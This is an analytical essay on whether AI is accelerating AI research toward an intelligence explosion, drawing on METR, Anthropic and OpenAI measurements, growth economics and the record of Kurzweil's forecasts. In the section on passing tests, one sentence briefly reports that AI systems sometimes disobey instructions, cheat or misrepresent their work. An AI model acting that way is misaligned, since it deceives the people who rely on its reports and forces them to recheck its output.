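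The world uses about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If the trend continued, a single machine would need all of it by about 2038, so the doubling must slow within twelve years unless the world builds power stations at an unprecedented rate. Chips are becoming more efficient, but not fast enough to stop power demand from rising. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the work done per unit of energy doubles about every three years, the same rate as compute per dollar.

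Physics limits how long that improvement can last. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. The 2025 supercomputer drew about 1,500 watts for each of its 200,000 chips. A chip of that generation performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so each operation took about 1.5 × 10^−12 joules, some 500 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. But an operation on two numbers involves many bits. If it erases a thousand of them, the gap is about 500,000-fold, or 19 doublings. At one doubling every three years, computers would reach the limit in the early 2080s.

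That date is only a rough guide. Ordinary silicon transistors will probably stop improving well before they reach Landauer's limit, because they need much more energy than the minimum to work reliably. Computers could in principle use less energy than the limit by computing without erasing information, but nobody has built a practical machine that does this.

Physics sets a more fundamental limit on computing speed, but it is too remote to matter. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second if all its energy went into computing. Such a computer would be a plasma at around a billion degrees. Today's chips would have to double in speed more than 118 times to match it, which would take nearly 160 years even at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every sixteen months.

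### Delays and lasting limits

Four-year chip factory builds, three-month training runs and a temporary shortage of text matter a great deal in a forecast for 2030 but very little in one for 2100. Even a strict compute bottleneck might only turn an explosion into slower growth. If spending on computing stayed flat and price-performance doubled every three years until 2100, the same money would buy about 20 million times as much compute as it does now. Researchers could then run far more experiments and might reach superintelligence without any sudden acceleration. However, Landauer's limit could interrupt the hardware trend before 2100.

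A ceiling on intelligence would be a more lasting obstacle. Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale, since nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in the correct order. The New Atlantis lists related claims of his, including that the dimensions of intelligence are not infinite and that intelligence is only one factor in progress. These are good reasons not to treat intelligence as one number, but they do not show that the ceiling is near the human level. A rectangle, for example, has only two dimensions but can be any size. An intelligence explosion also requires improvement in only one ability, building better AI. Chess programs have shown that the best human performance at a difficult mental task can be far below what is possible.

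Some experiments could last until 2100. Suppose a superintelligence designed a treatment tomorrow to let people live to 150. Early signs in cells and blood might make doctors confident within a few years that it worked, but a 40-year-old who took it immediately would be only 113 at the end of the century.

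## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The feedback equation describes AI research after machines have taken over all of it. They have not yet, but their share is growing fast, and in 2026 the leading companies began to publish figures. Most of these figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time, which can increase greatly without leading to better models much sooner.

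### Code, agents and supervision

Chan and colleagues report two measures of automation at Anthropic. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company approved in January 2025, and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

The second measure is more informative, since coding is only part of research. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74 percent, or smaller, if some of the automated work was not worth doing before. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives this second possibility as a reason to measure the value of work separately from its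 speed. People with AI tools take on extra tasks that the tools do quickly, which makes the time savings look more valuable than they are.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by that month. Such a system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI now aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August 2026, its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time.

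An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a day spent on a dead end counts as much as a day of useful work. OpenAI therefore also had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

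Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to rise as fast as these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025.

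### Proofs as evidence of quality

More activity might only mean more mediocre work, which is what Davis expected from a sped-up mediocre scientist. Recent mathematics is the best evidence against this. Capable people have tried and failed to solve long-open problems, and a proof is either right or wrong, so many poor attempts don't add up to a solution. OpenAI has published results on long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including advances in geometry, cryptography and complexity. In November 2026, Maier described an AI model's proof of 9/4 for the exponent of matrix multiplication. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model was not just filling in the details of an accepted view.

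These proofs show that AI can produce original, high-quality research. They are weaker evidence that AI can choose what to work on, since mathematicians had already identified the problems and agreed that they mattered. AI researchers also have no equivalent of a proof checker to verify which training method will work best at ten times the present scale.

There is some direct evidence about AI systems' judgement in their own field. Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems beat human experts at a safety research problem or at predicting which research ideas would succeed. An automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

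### Tasks that take people longer

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task, which may be very different from how long the AI takes. METR gives each model many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the odds of success halve each time the length doubles, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 80 percent of three-hour tasks, 50 percent of 12-hour tasks and 33 percent of 24-hour tasks.

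The newsletter Understanding AI gives these horizons:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1 and about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. Chan and colleagues similarly put the doubling time at seven months originally and about three since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers could expand reinforcement learning rapidly while it used little of their compute, but once it takes up a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as their total compute.

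The measure also has an upper limit. METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough of the tasks. When a model completes nearly all of them, METR can estimate only a minimum, and the best models of early 2026 were already near that point. Raising the limit is expensive, because someone has to design tasks that take weeks and pay experts to complete them.

An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of the kind in the test, not infinite intelligence. Suppose an AI system has a constant risk of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. A 12-hour horizon corresponds to a risk of about 5.6 percent an hour, and a 120-hour horizon to about 0.6 percent. If the risk fell to zero, the horizon would be infinite, like the number of tasks between failures in Ord's example, but the system might still be unable to do harder tasks.

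### Passing tests and doing useful work

Many of these tasks have clear answers that a program can score, but a good score does not guarantee useful work. When METR (2025) gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. Reviewers look for things that tests miss, such as whether other programmers can understand and maintain the code. Whitfill, Wu and colleagues found in March 2026 that many AI solutions that passed SWE-bench, a standard software test, would not be good enough to merge into a project's code.

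The problem persists in newer models. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work, so people must spend time checking it.

METR's trials with software developers are the best-known evidence that AI can help less than people expect. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

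That trial tested the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reports on a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

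METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

This kind of selection can hide a large effect. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer left out the long task, the trial would show no benefit. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

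Other ways of measuring productivity also have problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and AI-written code may be wordier. Surveys that ask researchers how much AI helps them are no more reliable. METR (2026) judged that one survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

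### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes a more direct approach and measures how fast the models themselves improve. It uses data that outsiders do not normally see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

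*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the data included measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and analyses of how much AI speeds up the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

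METR's published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Measurement | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
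| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The result depends partly on when the faster period is assumed to have begun. In Anthropic's April 2026 analysis, the speed-up was 1.86 times if the period started with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it started with the next model, Opus 4.6.

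If each additional point on such an index requires effective compute to grow by the same factor, doubling the pace means that a developer whose effective compute used to grow tenfold a year would now see it grow a hundredfold. But benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may not have sped up as much.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers still have to take much of the case on trust. METR says that even its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

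### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its reasons for now attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through problems. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed a similar change about a year later, so Anthropic may have just adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If so, the pace of improvement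 could have risen only once, without any feedback from AI speeding up AI research.

This would help explain why the speed-up is only 1.4 times when METR includes all developers. It also fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models. But it does not rule out METR's view that new training methods started the acceleration and AI assistance now sustains most of it.

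Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI for another reason. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Some of the acceleration then comes from the extra chips. Tadepalli infers this increase in experiment compute largely from the incentive, while METR's confident conclusion is about training compute. The source of the acceleration matters because a software-driven intelligence explosion would have to continue without more chips.

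If AI assistance is the main cause, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose that compute and software used to contribute one unit each to progress, and that compute still contributes one. Doubling the total to four units requires three from software, so software must improve three times as fast.

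If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in software research, the pace of research rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, and accounting for ideas getting harder to find raises the estimate to roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain, of twelvefold, although METR has found such reports unreliable.

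More compute for experiments would lower this estimate considerably. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of software research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling the pace takes 7.4 times as much labour if compute for experiments follows its old trend, but 4.2 times as much if compute is double that trend.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the assessment strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. If extra labour really has doubled the pace, compute cannot be as severe a bottleneck as some economists have argued. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, for example, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of software research, which is less than Cotra's calculation requires. But compute could still become a bottleneck later as AI labour grows.

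### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from more compute or other inputs.

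In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

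METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its early November filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic's policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that the doubling has already happened.

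### When acceleration would sustain itself

A doubled pace of progress is not enough for an intelligence explosion, even if AI causes the whole increase. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI systems could keep accelerating progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. Anthropic's recent progress does not meet that condition, because the company's spending on compute has been rising fast.

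If a company stopped hiring and buying chips, then under the estimates behind Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, each doubling of software quality would have to increase research labour by about 65 percent to keep the pace of research steady. If a tool made everyone ten times as productive but then stopped improving, research would at first go 25 times as fast. After five more doublings of software quality, it would be slower than before the tool arrived.

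The threshold therefore depends on how much research labour each improvement in software adds, which can be small even when AI already helps a great deal. With full automation, doubling software quality doubles the labour, which is more than enough to reach the threshold. As a rough model of partial automation, suppose AI does a fixed share s of the work and doubling software quality multiplies total labour by 2^s. At Anthropic's August share of 26 percent, each doubling would add about 20 percent to total labour. AI would have to do about 72 percent of the work to reach the threshold. This model understates the present feedback because better software also lets AI take over more of the work, but it leaves out compute bottlenecks, which would weaken the feedback.

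Drawing on Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it. METR's later measurements support this conclusion. A better estimate would require data on how each company divides its research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Most of those figures are still private, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report them.

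## What the record of economic growth suggests

Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast as before, but a singularity in Kurzweil's sense would also have to transform life outside AI companies. Economists would expect that change to raise output (the total value of the goods and services an economy produces) and productivity (output per hour of work, or per unit of labour and capital combined). Because output is measured in money, they do not have to choose a scale for intelligence. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, defines an economic singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year. US growth has long been about 2 percent.

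### A million years of acceleration

Over very long periods, growth has accelerated. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained this with two assumptions. First, inventing something costs the same however many people use it. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, doubling the population should make technology improve twice as fast. Second, for most of history, better technology increased the population instead of making people richer.

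Let A be the level of technology and p the population. With a fixed amount of land, output is A·p^α, where α is below 1 because crowding more people onto the same land lowers what each one produces. Technology grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person. If population always rises until income falls back to subsistence, it grows at the rate

g·p / (1 − α).

The growth rate is therefore proportional to population, which makes this singular growth.

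Kremer fitted a straight line relating population growth to population size, using estimates going back to one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with an increase of about 0.52 percentage points in annual population growth.

| Year | Population | Growth per year until the next estimate | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.005% | 0.002% |
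| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Starting from the population of 1960, the line reaches infinity around 2023. Three electrical engineers, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, made a similar extrapolation in 1960 and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. World population was about 8 billion on that date.

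Kremer found some separate support for his theory in societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, developed technology faster. But the early population figures are rough. Kremer also found signs of a break around 1800 when he ended his data in 1960. The Industrial Revolution may therefore have been a single jump instead of part of a smooth acceleration, which would be a weaker reason to expect another jump than a long acceleration would be.

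### A century and a half at 2 percent

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer. In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise, and birth rates fall once incomes are high enough. Better technology then no longer leads to many more people who can invent things, which ends the feedback between population and technology.

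Growth in living standards did not keep accelerating either. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) describes US growth as surprisingly stable at 2 percent a year for 150 years. Growth at that pace made people about twenty times richer, but electricity, cars and computers did not permanently raise the rate.

Jones argues that in the long run, living standards grow only as fast as the number of people worldwide who are looking for ideas. Education levels and the share of resources devoted to research have also risen since the 1950s, which has added to growth, but neither can rise forever. On this account, growth should slow as those increases end, unless something else increases the supply of researchers.

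The number of researchers must keep growing because ideas get harder to find, as Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb documented in 2020. Thorstad cites an 18-fold rise in chip research between 1971 and 2014, which means that effort doubled about every ten years. If progress is proportional to effort, the research staff of 1971 would have needed about 36 years to double the number of transistors on a 2014 chip, while the industry of 2014 could do it in two. In slides, Jones (2025) compares the whole economy to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run faster and faster to stay in the same place, and adds that AI could help.

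### Machines in place of people

AI could restore the feedback in Kremer's model, with machines taking the place of the extra people. More output would pay for more machines, which would do more research and produce more output.

Suppose that $100 worth of machines can make $40 of goods a year without any workers, and that the owners spend half of that on more machines. Ignoring wear and tear, output grows by 20 percent a year. If better technology lets the same machines make $80 of goods, output grows by 40 percent a year. In today's economy, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of workers to operate them, so each machine adds less than the last. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) shows that replacing labour removes this limit even in a standard textbook growth model.

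In Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017, published in a journal in 2021), the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital. If it is above 1, machines can make up for scarce workers. In one simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed number of workers, and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive every year, growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Almost all income then goes to the owners of capital, but output is so large that wages still rise, by 200 percent a year in year 80. If the elasticity is below 1, scarce labour holds the economy back, and growth in income per person falls towards zero.

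In a newer model, *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve as the economy accumulates data. Data or capital alone can produce only finite growth, but together they can make the model's output infinite at a finite date. The model suggests that this could happen even if labour and capital are complements today, with an elasticity below 1, because better data eventually lets machines replace people in individual tasks.

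### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus looked for six signs of an approaching singularity in US data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of his tests and adds others.

| What should happen near a singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital is above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped |
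| Productivity growth rises | Failed: slower since 1970 | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed | Strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Failed: falling slowly | Dropped |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Passed | Mild on two measures, strong on one |
| Productivity accelerates outside the technology industries | Failed | Dropped |

The last test addresses a common complaint that official figures miss the benefits of digital technology. Nordhaus agreed that they miss some of them. But if computers were improving other industries much more than the figures showed, those industries should have been producing more from the same measured inputs, and he found no broad acceleration in their productivity growth.

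Neither of the tests that passed implied that a singularity was near. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth exceeds 20 percent a year once capital receives about 80 percent of income. Capital's share had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology would take more than a century to reach the same share of the capital stock. These dates assume that slow trends stay linear, although the hypothesis predicts that they will speed up. The tests are therefore better evidence that a singularity had not begun by 2015 than of when one might begin.

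The Stanford lab dropped the test of capital relative to output because the ratio could move either way. Companies might raise it by building up machines before the machines become very productive, but a fully automated economy should get more output from each machine, which would lower it. Nordhaus's negative result on that test is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

Of the lab's 12 indicators, six are neutral, four give mild evidence of transformation and two give strong evidence. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Even the strong ratings need care, because an old upward trend can earn one just by continuing. An indicator is rated strong if it is higher than at least 95 percent of simulated values based on its behaviour before 2020, but the simulations stay centred on its 2010 level. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share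 of software and research in business assets, continue older upward trends.

### The slowest essential work

The main objection to explosive growth is that an economy needs many things that computers cannot supply. Nordhaus writes that consumers may love their iPhones but "cannot eat the electronic output". The economist William Baumol argued that when one industry improves quickly and another does not, spending can shift towards the slow one, which then holds back overall growth. Nordhaus tested this using 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 onwards. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a shrinking share of spending, but this reduced overall growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

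Jones calls the hard-to-improve tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as the computers people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. If software accounts for 2 percent of the economy, an unlimited free supply of it makes people only about 2 percent richer. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the gain follows the same formula as Amdahl's law, so most of it comes when the last tasks are automated. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft, where cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite.

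In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti estimate how fast the weak links might disappear. They find that machines' productivity at any given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Jones and Tonetti attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

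Their forecasts vary widely with the assumed speed of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites results in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that their fastest scenario, in which machines improve at the pace of Moore's law everywhere, reaches 13 percent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by then, because automation could happen earlier than the paper allows. Weak links can delay an explosion by decades, but the argument gives no reason why any particular link must last until 2100.

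Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding, but consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Growth that fast would require automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever machines produce, enough buyers and investment, no severe AI-driven cyberattacks, and explosive technological progress from automated research. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, and even 4.7 percent would double output in 15 years. They explicitly leave open what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.

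### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) asked in *Singularity draft review* how spending on computing changes as its price falls. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, spending rises by half, but if they buy only one and a half times as much, it falls by a quarter. Economists call the response of purchases to price the elasticity of demand, and an elasticity of 1 leaves spending unchanged.

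Quiggin described two possible futures. If the elasticity is below 1, computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth fades. For example, a sector that makes up 4 percent of the economy and grows by 30 percent a year adds 1.2 percentage points to growth, but only 0.3 points if its share falls to 1 percent. If the elasticity is above 1, digital technology takes over more and more of the economy, and those parts begin to grow as fast as computing does. Quiggin's example is communications, where progress jumped around 1990 from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent.

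Growth continues at a steady rate of about 3 percent only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, a condition Quiggin called a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above 1. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but he did not rule out unprecedented growth.

He reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, and again in November with a new introduction, *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He now thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics while leaving others largely unchanged. In that case, investors would lose most of the money they have put into giant data centres.

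One reply is that the elasticity depends on what computers can do. Past demand came from people who wanted calculations, documents and entertainment. If a computer can do an employee's whole job, its owner can compete for the much larger sum companies spend on wages. Quiggin accepts this for superintelligent agents, which he says would grow fast enough to take over the economy. His argument is therefore strong against the idea that cheap computing alone guarantees fast growth, but it cannot show how capable AI will become.

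Recent chip sales do not settle the question either. Sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year, while compute per dollar has improved by roughly 26 percent a year. If lower prices explained all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 4. But much of the spending is a bet on future customers, and improvements in AI have increased demand independently of price.

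### Productivity and jobs in 2026

After Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, the US economy grew no faster than before. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, growth between 2002 and 2024 exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged this "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

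More recent figures do not support the idea of an economy-wide acceleration, though one year's estimate is noisy. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour rose by about 2.5 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But companies can raise output per hour by adding equipment or using it more intensively. Productivity corrected for both grew by only 0.07 percent.

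Spending on AI can also raise output before AI does any useful work. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, cites Jason Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. The article puts productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9 percent, close to the long-run average, even though more people and companies were adopting AI.

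Particular industries and groups of workers show clearer signs of change. Fortune (2026) quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who inferred a large contribution from AI because information and communication companies were producing more with fewer employees. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no widespread job losses but reported that the AI employment gap for young workers had widened to 19 percent.

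In *Now you see it, now you don't*, Khanna (2026) reports that Michael Spence, another Nobel laureate, thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics. This is plausible for free services, whose value to users can far exceed their price. It is much less plausible for a singularity that replaces most human labour, because factories, hospitals and builders would then produce far more goods and services that people pay for.

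Weak growth is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but only weak evidence about whether progress is accelerating inside AI companies. If such companies account for half a percent of output and double their sales in a year, they add half a percentage point to economic growth, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. A better model adds nothing to sales until it is released. AI research could therefore accelerate well before national statistics showed any effect, and the weak links elsewhere in the economy would lengthen the delay.

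Interest rates could give an earlier signal. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher returns. The Stanford lab found that ten-year US interest rates, after inflation, were elevated but not clearly outside their historical range. Investors do not seem to expect explosive growth soon, although they could be wrong. A ten-year rate also mostly reflects expectations for the next decade.

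## Forecasts for this century and their track record

Evidence about expectations beyond the next decade comes from forecasts that give a date or a probability. Some are now old enough to check, and both optimists and sceptics about AI have made large mistakes.

### Vinge's thirty years

In a 1993 paper, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. They still lacked the means in 2023, when GPT-4, the best public model, succeeded at only about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes. Vinge also gave an outer limit of 2030, which has not yet passed.

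Earlier researchers' forecasts were further off. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field. Its organizers wanted machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and expected a well-chosen group to make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a single summer. Another case is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument in the 1960s that AI's early successes would not lead to general intelligence, which was the better forecast for several decades.

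### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil has made far more dated predictions than Vinge, and he has scored many of them himself. He counted 102 of 108 predictions for 2009 as correct in one tally and 127 of 147 in another. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) took 172 predictions for 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book and had nine volunteers rate some or all of them on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering website, gave harsher ratings. In 2020, another 34 volunteers rated 105 of the book's predictions for 2019.

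| Who scored | Predictions for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% or 94% | not comparable |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Website volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 65% |

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's assessment and the volunteers' comes from how the predictions are worded and counted. Readers of Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil calls a technology "typical" when they would call it only common. He also wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so a failed prediction counted as half right. Counting claims separately can also lower the score. If three claims depend on a fourth that fails, Kurzweil may count one mistake where the volunteers count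 four.

Nobody knows how well an informed person would have done in 1999 with equally specific predictions, so it is hard to say whether 42 percent is good. Armstrong thought it was much better than chance and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The lower score for 2019 suggests that his predictions get less accurate the further ahead he looks, which matters for a date he set forty years ahead.

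Many of the worst failures concerned virtual reality, which has little to do with machine intelligence. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought Kurzweil had been too optimistic about hardware and biology, predicting carbon nanotube chips, for example, but much more accurate about software such as speech recognition and translation. Lanier and Allen had expected software to be the weak point in his forecasts.

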